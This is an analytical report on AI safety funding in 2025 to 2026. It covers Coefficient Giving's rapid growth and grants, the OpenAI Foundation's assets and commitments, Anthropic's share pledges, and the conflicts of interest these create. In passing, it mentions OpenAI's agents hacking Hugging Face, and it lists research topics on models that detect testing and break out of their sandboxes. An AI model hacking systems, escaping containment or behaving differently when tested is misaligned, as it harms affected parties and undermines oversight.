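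The split was equal because the evaluators could not tell which fund was better after ten days with partial access, not because they found the two equally good. They mostly judged whether each fund made decisions sensibly, since many projects were new and experts often disagreed about whether a grant would do good or harm.

By 2026 even this limited check had lapsed for AI, leaving donors who were choosing an AI adviser with no current independent review from Giving What We Can. Both recommended funds were closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the organisation approached eight evaluators it might review and found only one, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, available and ready, so no AI fund was under review. The others may have had good reasons to wait, since a new fund has little to assess.

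A client can do some checking alone, for example by comparing Longview's numerical predictions with what happened. If an adviser gave each of twenty outcomes a 70% chance, about fourteen should have happened, and a result of eight would suggest overconfidence. But an adviser can correctly predict that a think tank will hire five people without knowing whether their work will reduce any risk. A client could also ask to see rejected projects and follow up on a few that went ahead with other funding.

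### Is closed sourcing fair, and does it work?

Funders who choose their own grantees spare applicants the wasted effort of a large open call. The grantmaking.ai round in 2026, for example, received 581 applications and made 33 grants. A funder with one employee could hardly read that many proposals, and applicants invited by Longview or Astralis at least know that the funder is seriously interested.

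Founders still spend time seeking money under closed sourcing, however. They write emails, ask for introductions and travel to conferences, and nobody counts those hours. This work is hardest for people who live far from San Francisco or London or who have no colleagues in the field. Open applications can also be short, such as BlueDot's Rapid Grants application, which takes about 15 minutes.

Funders that take open applications can also move quickly, which weakens speed as an argument for funders choosing their own grantees. Longview says it can act on urgent opportunities within days, which mattered for its emergency grants for the EU AI Act because legislators don't wait for a grant round. But BlueDot, one of two funders that *Find funding fast* recommends for their speed, takes open applications, and its Rapid Grants take five days on average. Both Longview and BlueDot are quick because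 few people have to agree, although for a grant of several million dollars it probably also helps if staff already know the organisation.

Confidentiality is a better argument for closed funders. A group that negotiates with officials, or works with researchers in China, may be unable to describe its plans on a public platform. A private application form would protect those plans equally well, but it would also bring in proposals from strangers whom the funder could not easily trust with sensitive information. However, confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking the results. The Frontier AI Fund has no small donors, but if it did, they would have no way to learn what it supports.

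The main objection to closed sourcing is that it rewards connections. Longview's longlist depends on its staff and the experts they know, and Zhang's choices depend on whom he meets. A closed funder can also miss projects it would never have thought to request, which is why EA Funds argues for the Transformative AI Fund's open form.

Open application forms do not solve this problem by themselves, because evaluators at the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also relied on their personal networks. But a stranger who applies has some chance of a grant and leaves a record that others can examine. A closed fund has no such record of people its staff never considered, so nobody can calculate their success rate.

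Closed sourcing therefore makes most sense for large or sensitive grants to organisations with a record that staff can investigate. It is much less suited to first grants to unknown people. The two kinds of funding depend on each other, since Longview and Astralis can find a promising young organisation more easily if someone has already paid its founders to start work.

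## Coefficient Giving's growth to a billion dollars a year, 2025 to 2026

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), advising donors other than Good Ventures had become a core part of its work by early that year, but many people still assumed that it and Good Ventures were the same organisation. The word "Open" also referred partly to the staff's early practice of publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which they gave up when it became impractical as the organisation grew.

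When Coefficient changed its name, it also turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can join. Each fund has a web page that shows a selection of grants and names the donors who agree to be listed. Coefficient Giving (2025) also offers to prepare a list of possible grants for donors who want to make the final choices themselves, and to teach donors who are new to a subject. It is seeking donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Many wealthy people had told its staff that they would give more if they were confident of finding excellent projects.

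New donors have so far mattered much less for AI than for other causes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time of the change that outside donors had given more than $300 million on Open Philanthropy's advice, mostly to global health. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient's AI teams, expected about $1 billion for AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures alone. To find more donors, Coefficient advertised for a *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships* in the San Francisco Bay Area to help new philanthropists give to AI safety and biosecurity.

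### The AI teams

Emily Oehlsen and George Rosenfeld lead the division for global catastrophic risks (GCR). Coefficient Giving's *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)* lists five teams in the division. One works on biosecurity, and the other four work wholly or partly on AI:

- **Technical AI Safety** funds research on reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI.
- **AI Governance and Policy** funds work on the laws, policies, norms and institutions that govern how companies develop and release the most capable systems. A Coefficient Giving job page calls it the largest AI team.
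- **GCR Capacity Building** pays for training, mentoring, events, shared offices, media and other ways to bring people into the field. In September 2026 it passed its career grants to BlueDot.
- **Short Timelines Special Projects** looks for new initiatives that would be especially useful if transformative AI arrived soon, and helps to start them, according to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*, a profile of the team's head.

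The last team started in 2025. The others plan for a range of possible arrival dates.

### From $168 million to $1 billion

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that it had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

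Coefficient had been much less certain in March, when its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in a letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some teams would spend their time creating organisations that could use large sums in 2027 and 2028. On a later job page, Coefficient forecast about $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together. By September, the forecast for AI alone had passed that amount, and biosecurity had received another $150 million.

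AI safety has also become a larger share of Coefficient's giving. The $351 million was about a third of what it gave across all causes in 2025. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the total was on track to reach $2 billion in 2026, so AI would make up about half.

The public grants lists give different figures. The table compares them with Coefficient's own totals, using Manifund's count for the lists.

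| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments to technical safety, security and field-building | $168M | $351M | Over $1B expected |
| Technical AI Safety team | $46M | $157M | — |
| Public list: Navigating Transformative AI Fund | — | $324.3M | $240.6M by 1 November |
| Public list: GCR Opportunities Fund | — | $85.0M | $46.3M by 1 November |

The first row presumably includes the technical team's grants. If so, the team's share of the total rose from 27% in 2024 to 45% in 2025, and its grants accounted for about 60% of the increase in the total.

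For 2025, the lists exceed Coefficient's own total by $58 million, probably because they cover more kinds of work. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund also pays for governance and policy, according to My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, whereas Coefficient's description of the $351 million doesn't mention policy. The GCR Opportunities Fund covers catastrophic risks in general, so some of its grants may have little to do with AI.

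The lists are missing much of Coefficient's giving for 2026. They add up to $287 million for the first ten months, less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone. Manifund found that they omit three large grants: $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research and $10 million for a new mathematics institute. Adding these brings the total to about $527 million, roughly half of the forecast.

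Some of the rest may be grants that Coefficient has approved but not yet paid. Coefficient's *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions* asks grantees not to announce a grant until the money arrives and Coefficient confirms that the grant is public. Other grants may have been due in November and December. Until the lists are updated, outsiders have to rely on Coefficient's own statements for most of the growth.

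### Larger grants, approved faster

Oehlsen says the rush is mainly because she thinks transformative AI could arrive within a few years and expects many new donors to enter the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more to them than the same sum in two years. She is unsure of both forecasts but believes most of the work would be worth funding even if AI advanced more slowly.

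Coefficient's staff now spend less time investigating each grant. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and staff have removed other steps that caused delays, especially for proposals clearly above their standard. The technical team had already changed its approval process for its 2025 request for proposals, and other teams then considered similar changes. Grants have also become larger. More than half of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million that Coefficient has ever made date from 2026.

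Resolution received the largest commitment. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), it was founded in June 2026, a month before it announced the money. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI); two members of AISI's alignment team; and several people from Timaeus. They want to use AI systems to do part of the mathematical and experimental work needed to show that a superintelligent system would be safe.

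The agreement took six weeks from the first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient committed $108 million outright. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. These conditions protect Coefficient from paying for staff and compute that Resolution can't use, but they don't depend on how much Resolution learns about alignment.

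Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to find others once it has results. Resolution pays much more than most nonprofits and universities, which helps it compete with AI companies for staff but may also draw people from smaller safety groups and governments. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes had struggled to keep staff. A $160 million grant to a group that recruits from one of them makes this harder. The AISI team that Resolution recruited from had run the Alignment Project, whose second round became unlikely in 2026. The departures may have contributed, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

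Redwood Research and Epoch AI were already established when Coefficient increased their funding. Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025, and its latest grant to Redwood is more than $70 million. In the summer of 2026, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Epoch's renewal of $68 million over three years is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four, which raises its average annual support to at least 2.7 times the earlier level. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity and adding programmes on the economics of AI.

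The fastest of the four grants went to Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved $10 million in initial funding 12 days after first speaking with him.

These four commitments come to at least $308 million, about 30% of the $1 billion forecast.

### Project Tailwind

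Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, its call for founders, on 9 September 2026. *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have accident investigators, trial regulators and independent auditors. Coefficient wants people to build similar institutions for AI. In May, Muehlhauser had listed some of the gaps his colleagues saw, including the lack of a credible scorecard for AI companies and a shortage of independent auditors.

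Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three stages of funding.

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–2 million | Test an idea and build a team over 9–18 months |
| Seed | $2–20 million | Launch and expand an organisation over 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Expand a proven organisation, or start a new one with exceptional founders |

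Founders whose idea is going well after three months of pre-seed funding can apply for seed money immediately. Pre-seed applicants don't need a legal entity, but seed applicants need either one or a charity that will hold the money for them.

Coefficient is especially interested in people who have built complex hardware or secure software, done machine-learning research, audited risky systems or started organisations. It also wants good communicators and people with a record of spotting talent. Many people it hopes to attract work at AI companies, so budgets can include competitive salaries. Applicants may propose their own ideas or a new team inside an existing group. Coefficient advises them to talk first to people already working on the problem. It will consider funding a company if the work has a charitable purpose and the company is a public-benefit corporation, a form whose directors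 must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit. By default, Coefficient gives away any shares it receives from investing in AI companies.

Promising candidates submit a proposal describing their record, skills and plans. The strongest then have a short pitch meeting with staff, and some candidates can go straight to the meeting. Coefficient aims to decide and pay soon afterwards. It is also using talent scouts, pitch days and a reward for referring successful founders, since the best candidates may not be looking for grants.

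Coefficient uses software to reject proposals that are not directly about catastrophic risks from AI or that seem to be AI-generated, and it warns that it won't answer everyone. A small error rate could therefore remove good founders without anyone noticing. If 1,000 people wrote their own proposals and the software wrongly flagged 2% of them, 20 would be rejected before a person had read their work, and some might never learn why. The rule saves staff from reading many empty proposals, but it may also exclude a capable engineer who used AI to improve their English. By contrast, the 2026 call on interacting AI agents let applicants draft with AI.

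### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

While recruiting in May 2026, Muehlhauser argued that AI safety lacked grantmakers more than money. Dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but they relied on very few advisers. He thought a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He wrote that if Coefficient hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient often hired fewer people than it had planned, and it extended this hiring round because too few people had applied.

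The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: METR, MATS, Apollo, the Tarbell Center and Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI models. SFF's temporary evaluators direct millions to such groups within a month or two, because the groups seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this is easy and works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if it is too hard to do quickly, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

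Alexander also doubted that Coefficient wanted most of the people its appeals would attract. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues had said that grantmakers needed to be relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Muehlhauser partly disagreed, replying that some posts require years of experience but generalists can start straight after university. He said that four people his team had hired early in their careers had each directed a lot of money within 18 months. The number of managers at Coefficient limited how many beginners it could take on. Another reader pointed out that all four had studied at Harvard or Oxford, so the shortage may partly reflect where Coefficient finds its staff.

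Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient admires might still lack money:

- It wants a wider range of donors, and money from elsewhere is scarcer than Coefficient's.
- It could spend more and do some good, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- It has found new uses for money since its last grant, and staff can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or a larger grant.

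He added that Alexander's information might sometimes be out of date, because Coefficient had just approved a large grant that few people knew about. Another reader noted that Coefficient had already funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year, though perhaps with less money than Alexander had in mind.

Muehlhauser did not know many of SFF's latest grantees. Many others were past Coefficient grantees that he was happy to fund generously, and he guessed that his four reasons explained a lot of their funding gaps. He had private information that made him pessimistic about some of the rest, and wondered whether SFF's evaluators would still have supported them if the evaluators had had more time. He expected his new staff to spend most of their time planning strategy and on the slower work of creating organisations.

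Only the last two of his four reasons involve a shortage of staff. A group that wants more donors, or falls below Coefficient's standard, would have the same funding gap even if Coefficient doubled its team. Muehlhauser didn't say how common each reason was, so his reply shows that funding gaps can coexist with a shortage of grantmakers, but not that the shortage causes most of them.

Alexander's dilemma leaves out the possibility that SFF's quick decisions work partly because Coefficient and others have already investigated many of the applicants. A quick grant can also do good, but less per dollar than Coefficient requires.

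Much of the disagreement disappears when renewals and new organisations are counted separately. Suppose a grantmaker works 1,600 hours a year, and renewing a $10 million grant takes 40 hours, while helping create an organisation that would receive the same amount takes 400. The grantmaker could renew 40 grants, worth $400 million, or help create four organisations, worth $40 million. If Coefficient mainly wants new organisations, its staff won't have time to give away all its money, even though they could quickly give more to groups they already know.

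The September figures support both men's views. Redwood and Epoch received at least $138 million, the kind of increase Alexander wanted for successful organisations. Coefficient also sped up after simplifying its procedures. People hired from a round that closed in late May could hardly have produced much of August's $352 million, so part of the bottleneck was probably the process rather than the number of grantmakers. But Oehlsen still called staff time the main limit on what her division could achieve.

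Muehlhauser's estimate of $30 million or more per recruit counts all the grants a person would handle, including some that a colleague would have made anyway, perhaps a few months later. It is also higher than the average of about $23 million each, which comes from dividing $1 billion by the 43 grantmaking staff on Coefficient's AI teams, by Manifund's count. But even if only a tenth of the $30 million were additional, the benefit would far exceed the cost of hiring, since the top salary Coefficient Giving advertised in 2026 was $319,500.

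Donors can also use other grantmakers, as Moskovitz did in SFF's 2026 Main Round. Staff time probably limits how many new organisations Coefficient can create, but it explains much less well why a group Coefficient knows and likes is short of money.

### What faster approval may cost

Requiring fewer approvals saves time but gives colleagues fewer chances to object. This can still be worthwhile. Suppose Coefficient makes 100 grants a year and 80 succeed. If a faster process lets it make 200 grants and 140 succeed, the failure rate rises from 20% to 30%, but the field gains 60 more successful projects a year.

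This calculation assumes that failed grants only waste money, but a bad grant can also help a harmful project or draw good researchers into a weak one. One reader of the May exchange cited the 2017 OpenAI grant as a reason to be careful. But that grant followed a long investigation, so more scrutiny doesn't guarantee a good grant.

Scrutiny matters less for Redwood and Epoch, because Coefficient has years of their work to judge. Tsimerman's institute had no track record, and in 12 days staff could confirm his reputation and discuss his plans but could hardly learn whether leading mathematicians would produce useful safety research. Coefficient limited its risk by starting with $10 million. Resolution's founders had strong track records, but Coefficient promised the new organisation $108 million before it had produced any results. Project Tailwind's stages would allow a more gradual approach,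 though exceptional founders can go straight to the largest stage.

In 2025 Coefficient also lost Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who worked on its broad AI strategy and might have questioned its plans. Berger writes in his letter that Coefficient needs more researchers who can turn strategy work into funding plans. He also warns against funders thinking they have all the answers and treating grantees like subcontractors. That risk grows as Coefficient's staff design more of the organisations they fund.

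Outsiders can do less to make up for this than they could in 2017, when Open Philanthropy published its doubts about grants as large as OpenAI's. Coefficient's September announcement describes each of its four main examples in only a few sentences, and three of those grants were still missing from its public lists in November. Critics may learn of a grant only after the recipient has hired staff and signed leases. If Coefficient published a page of reasons, doubts and predictions for each grant above $20 million, outsiders could point out mistakes before the next renewal. Writing that page would take little time for a grant of that size.

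## Money from AI companies and their staff, 2025 to 2026

Most of the new money that AI safety funders expect is still held as shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. The shares belong to a foundation, Anthropic's founders and thousands of employees. They have to go through several steps before a research group can spend the money, and a gift can shrink or stall at each step.

### How a share becomes a grant

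A research group can't pay salaries with shares in a private company, so the shares have to be sold first. Until the company lists on a stock exchange, selling them usually requires its permission and a private buyer. In 2025 Anthropic itself offered to buy up to 20% of each person's shares from current and former staff with at least two years' service, at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* gives the limit as $2 million a person.

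Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The sale raised a record $81 billion, but very little of it went to potential donors. Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million of the 980 million shares on offer, for about $2 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). The company keeps the rest for computing, hiring and other costs. Many employees can't sell or donate much before spring 2027.

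OpenAI is further from a listing. It applied confidentially in June 2026 and was planning to list in 2027, but had set no date by 5 December, according to the Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). Its revenue was running about 20% below its internal target for the last quarter of 2026, and it had found $11 billion of the $20 billion it was trying to raise privately.

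Donors often give shares to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that sells the shares and holds the proceeds. In the United States the donor can claim a tax deduction immediately and recommend grants from the account years later, because the law sets no deadline for spending the money. The donor can't take the gift back, but a research group may wait a long time to receive any of it.

An employer can increase a gift of shares by matching it. Suppose an Anthropic employee gives a charity 10,000 shares worth $83 each, and the company adds three shares for each one given. The charity then has 40,000 shares worth $3.32 million. If the price falls to $50 before the charity sells, it will have only $2 million to grant.

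### The OpenAI Foundation

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with regulators on a new structure that left the foundation's board in charge of the business and settled the size of the foundation's stake, then worth $130 billion (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). The stake was about 26% of the company.

The Foundation's tax filing for 2025, made public in December 2026, lists holdings of about $167 billion on 31 December 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times, ranks the Foundation above Harvard University and the Gates Foundation by assets. The Foundation had started 2025 with about $14 million.

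The value of these holdings depends on what investors will pay for OpenAI. The company had hoped to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but later settled for $1.25 trillion, according to *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари* on the Macedonian site Denar.mk. On a 26% stake, that difference is worth $39 billion, about 21 times what all the funders in Manifund's table expected to give in 2026. The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen as new investors bought in, so its paper loss would be somewhat smaller.

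Bret Taylor chairs both the Foundation and OpenAI. In March 2026 he announced the people who would lead its programmes, and said the board was looking for an executive director (Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026)). The OpenAI Foundation now has three programmes:

- **Life Sciences and Curing Diseases**, under Jacob Trefethen, who came from Coefficient Giving.
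- **AI Resilience**, under Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI.
- **Civil Society and Philanthropy**, under Anna Makanju, formerly OpenAI's vice president of global impact.

It is developing its work on jobs and the economy as a separate programme. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who won a Future of Life Institute grant in 2015, joined the board.

AI Resilience is the programme closest to AI safety research. It covers defence against biological threats and cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The work on young people mostly falls outside AI safety, but the rest fits a broad definition that includes catastrophic misuse. Manifund could name only three people on the resilience team, including Dan Wattendorf, who leads its biological work. The Foundation was advertising for a programme officer in model safety, so it may have approved its first safety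 grants before hiring the person who would normally manage them.

### What the Foundation has announced, approved and paid

In October 2025 the Foundation made its largest pledge, $25 billion for health and AI resilience, without giving a time frame. In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion within a year. At $1 billion a year, the full $25 billion would take 25 years.

The $1 billion target counts grant agreements that the Foundation has approved, including money it has yet to pay.

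| Date | Announced in specific commitments | Approved | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September 2026 | $815M | Over $750M | Nearly $200M |
| Early December 2026 | — | $1B | Hundreds of millions |

The December figures come from *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that also draws on the New York Times. By its own measure, the Foundation met its target about four months early. Grantees had received only about a quarter of the approved money by late September, which is normal for multi-year grants.

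Much of the money is for purposes other than AI safety, as a selection of the Foundation's announcements shows.

| Commitment | Sum | What the public knows about recipients |
|---|---|---|
| AI resilience grants | Over $130M | No list by 1 November |
| Workers and economies | $250M | First projects due later in 2026 |
| Public Data for Health | Over $125M | Examples named |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50M | All 163 nonprofits named |
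| City services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50M in total | Open call for cities |

*Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) explains that many useful scientific datasets never appear because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes unrestricted grants to local charities, arts groups and newsrooms. The money for workers will pay for research on the labour market, help for people who are losing jobs, and work on sharing AI's economic gains, according to The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026) is a partner in the cities programme, and the $50 million covers the whole partnership. These grants may be worthwhile, but none of them funds research on controlling advanced AI.

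The resilience grants would make up about 13% of the $1 billion if they stayed near $130 million, or 25% if Manifund's estimate of $250 million is right. In June the Foundation promised to publish the list soon, with more grants to follow.

The 2025 tax filing doesn't identify the recipients, because the grants were made later. It shows about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations in 2025, of which $40.5 million went to 208 nonprofits through the first People-First AI Fund. That leaves about half a million dollars for everything else, so Manifund is right, or very nearly right, to record no AI safety giving for that year. The nonprofit gave more to safety in 2024, when its $7.6 million in grants included $1 million for the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley. If next year's filing appears on the same schedule, and the Foundation publishes nothing sooner,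 outsiders will see a full list of its 2026 grants in about December 2027.

The OpenAI Foundation's giving is also small relative to its $167 billion in assets. It is not legally a private foundation, so its board can decide how quickly to give. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion.

### Anthropic's founders, staff and fund

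Anthropic has no equivalent foundation. Its shares could reach charities by three routes, each with different people in control.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares. In October 2026 they held about $99 billion of stock at the latest private price, so the pledge was worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the listing price less than four weeks later, it was worth $112 billion. Each $10 change in the share price changes the pledge's value by about $13.5 billion. On the first day of trading, the stock opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which reduced the pledge's value by about $19 billion.

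Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's listing documents describe the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable. The pledge shows what the founders intend, but a research group can't count on the money when hiring.

Employees can pledge shares too, and Anthropic adds up to three for each one. About half of the staff take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites one estimate that about 2,800 employees hold at least $1 million in vested shares before tax, and another that 598 hold at least $100 million. If the second estimate is even roughly correct, AI safety groups that for years depended mainly on Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn could soon ask hundreds of very rich people for money. That would widen the range of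 opinions among funders about what deserves support, though the employees' fortunes would all shrink if Anthropic's share price fell.

Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline it has not yet disclosed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* reported that the plan needed shareholders' approval when Anthropic announced it in October. The fund would be a company that Anthropic owns outright, so Anthropic would control the shares until the fund spent them. Anthropic has suggested using the fund for large gifts to nonprofits, direct payments to groups of people and help for workers, but it has not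 promised any of the money to AI safety.

Anthropic says founders' pledges, staff pledges, company matching and the fund together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public purposes. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch total of $156 billion for the fund, staff pledges and company matches. That total probably leaves out the founders, since adding their $112 billion gives $268 billion, or 18% of the company, which is close to Anthropic's figure. If so, staff pledges and matching are worth about $81 billion, more than the fund.

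Donors have actually given much less so far, and there seems to be no public total for what founders and staff have given to AI safety. At the time of the listing, at least one co-founder planned to donate within weeks, according to KSL. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new wealth. But Berger told him that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much to expect, because the donors would decide individually. Charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare hope to attract the same donors.

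### How much could arrive each year?

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, who runs public goods work at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known forecast. She estimated that the expected stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Her lower figure of $37 billion a year assumes donors spend 10% of those assets annually. Berger compares that with four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than a tenth of all American giving.

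Her upper figure is $100 billion a year. To give that much, donors would need $1 trillion in assets at the same 10% rate, or would have to spend 27% a year if they had $370 billion. The table shows yearly giving, in billions of dollars, for different share values and spending rates.

| Philanthropic assets | 2% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $185B (shares halve) | 3.7 | 9.3 | 18.5 | 37 |
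| $370B (Ransohoff's estimate) | 7.4 | 18.5 | 37 | 74 |
| $555B (shares rise by half) | 11.1 | 27.8 | 55.5 | 111 |

By December the estimate of assets looked low. Anthropic's pledges and fund are worth about $268 billion at the listing price, and the OpenAI Foundation held $167 billion at the end of 2025, for a total of about $435 billion.

The spending rate looks much too high, at least for the largest owner. The OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in eight months, a rate of $1.5 billion a year, or less than 1% of its holdings. If it continued at that pace and everyone connected with Anthropic gave 10%, the total would be about $28 billion a year. Even that total assumes the founders keep a revocable promise and start giving soon. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects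 AI donors to act with more urgency than earlier ones, because many believe the technology is dangerous and close to transforming society.

AI safety would receive only part of any such total. A 5% share of $37 billion would be $1.85 billion a year, about as much as all the funders in Manifund's table expected to give in 2026. A 1% share would be $370 million, a little less than Coefficient gave in 2025. The forecast does not predict which causes the new donors will support, so they could double the field's funding or increase it only modestly.

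### Gifts of computing power and other gifts with conditions

AI companies also give things other than unrestricted money. On 13 October 2026 Nvidia promised computing power for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. It valued the gift at $250 million over five years, an average of $50 million a year. A group that would have bought the computing power anyway can spend the savings on staff, but one that mainly needs researchers gains much less. Nvidia's valuation may also be higher than what researchers would have paid.

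Mercor, which supplies AI developers with human experts to help train their models, announced a $5 million AI safety fund in September 2026. The fund covers researchers' time, conference costs, the use of commercial AI models, and the time of experts from Mercor's platform. Suitable topics include models that detect when people are testing them and models that break out of the closed systems they run in. Applicants must be in the US or UK, and the money goes to their institution. Small startups can apply unless they sell AI training data, as Mercor's competitors do. Researchers can take part of an award as work by Mercor's experts, so some of the $5 million may stay with Mercor.

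Anthropic's $150 million for Claude Corps is even less related to safety research. The program will place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits for a year to help the organizations use AI, according to Fortune (2026). The fellows train on Claude, Anthropic's own model, so the gift could also win customers. The OpenAI Foundation's community grants avoid this problem because recipients can use any company's tools or none.

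OpenAI's contribution to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project comes with fewer conditions. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, which the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy administers, and said that its money would not influence how the project chooses grantees (Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*). The project's rules would have let OpenAI score proposals, but OpenAI announced its gift in the same month that the project announced the winners, probably too late to affect the ranking.

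### Will researchers depend on the companies they assess?

Suppose a laboratory tests Anthropic's models and gets 60% of its budget from people who each give a fixed number of Anthropic shares every year. If the laboratory publishes a damaging report and the share price drops by 30%, it loses 18% of its budget, even if no donor has read the report or objected to it. The director would know before publishing that the report could reduce the laboratory's budget in this way.

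Donors could also deliberately give less to critics, and researchers might soften their findings to avoid losing funding. It is too early to say how often either will happen, because most of the giving from company fortunes has barely begun. Self-censorship will remain hard to measure because unpublished warnings leave no record.

The risk that company money will bias research depends on the work. A mathematician who proves a theorem about learning algorithms isn't judging any company, and other mathematicians can check the proof whoever paid for it. An auditor or incident investigator has to make judgements that outsiders can't easily repeat, often from confidential data. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, could criticise OpenAI without endangering its main source of income, which is Coefficient. A group that relied on grants from the OpenAI Foundation could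 not, because Taylor chairs both OpenAI and the Foundation, and the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success. Christiano brings long experience of alignment research to the board, but Karnofsky's years as an OpenAI director are a reason not to expect one director to have much influence.

Redwood's position in relation to Anthropic could become less comfortable if Anthropic's staff became Coefficient's largest donors. Coefficient's grantees would then need the goodwill of people with a fortune in Anthropic shares. At present, Berger is plainly right to say that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", since Good Ventures supplies most of its AI money.

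Anthropic has given money to Public First Action, a group that campaigns on AI policy. It answered the charge of self-interest by arguing that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. That may be true, but a large company can also gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet. Anthropic says its new fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political giving, but the company can still make such gifts with other money.

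### What Coefficient and Astralis refuse to keep

Coefficient Giving has a conflict of interest when it invests in AI companies, because it also funds policy work that could affect their value. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, the shares from such investments go to the Against Malaria Foundation rather than to Coefficient or Good Ventures. The foundation pays for mosquito nets and has no part in AI policy. It says Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

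This arrangement removes most of the financial motive, but Coefficient could still benefit indirectly. As a major funder of global health, it could cut its own grants to the charity as the donated shares rose in value, and every dollar of profit would then free a dollar for it to spend elsewhere. The rule works fully only if Coefficient keeps the two budgets separate. The rule also covers only what Coefficient and Good Ventures receive from these investments. It doesn't limit gifts from AI company staff, many of whom will soon be able to give, and Coefficient is expanding its advice to rich donors.

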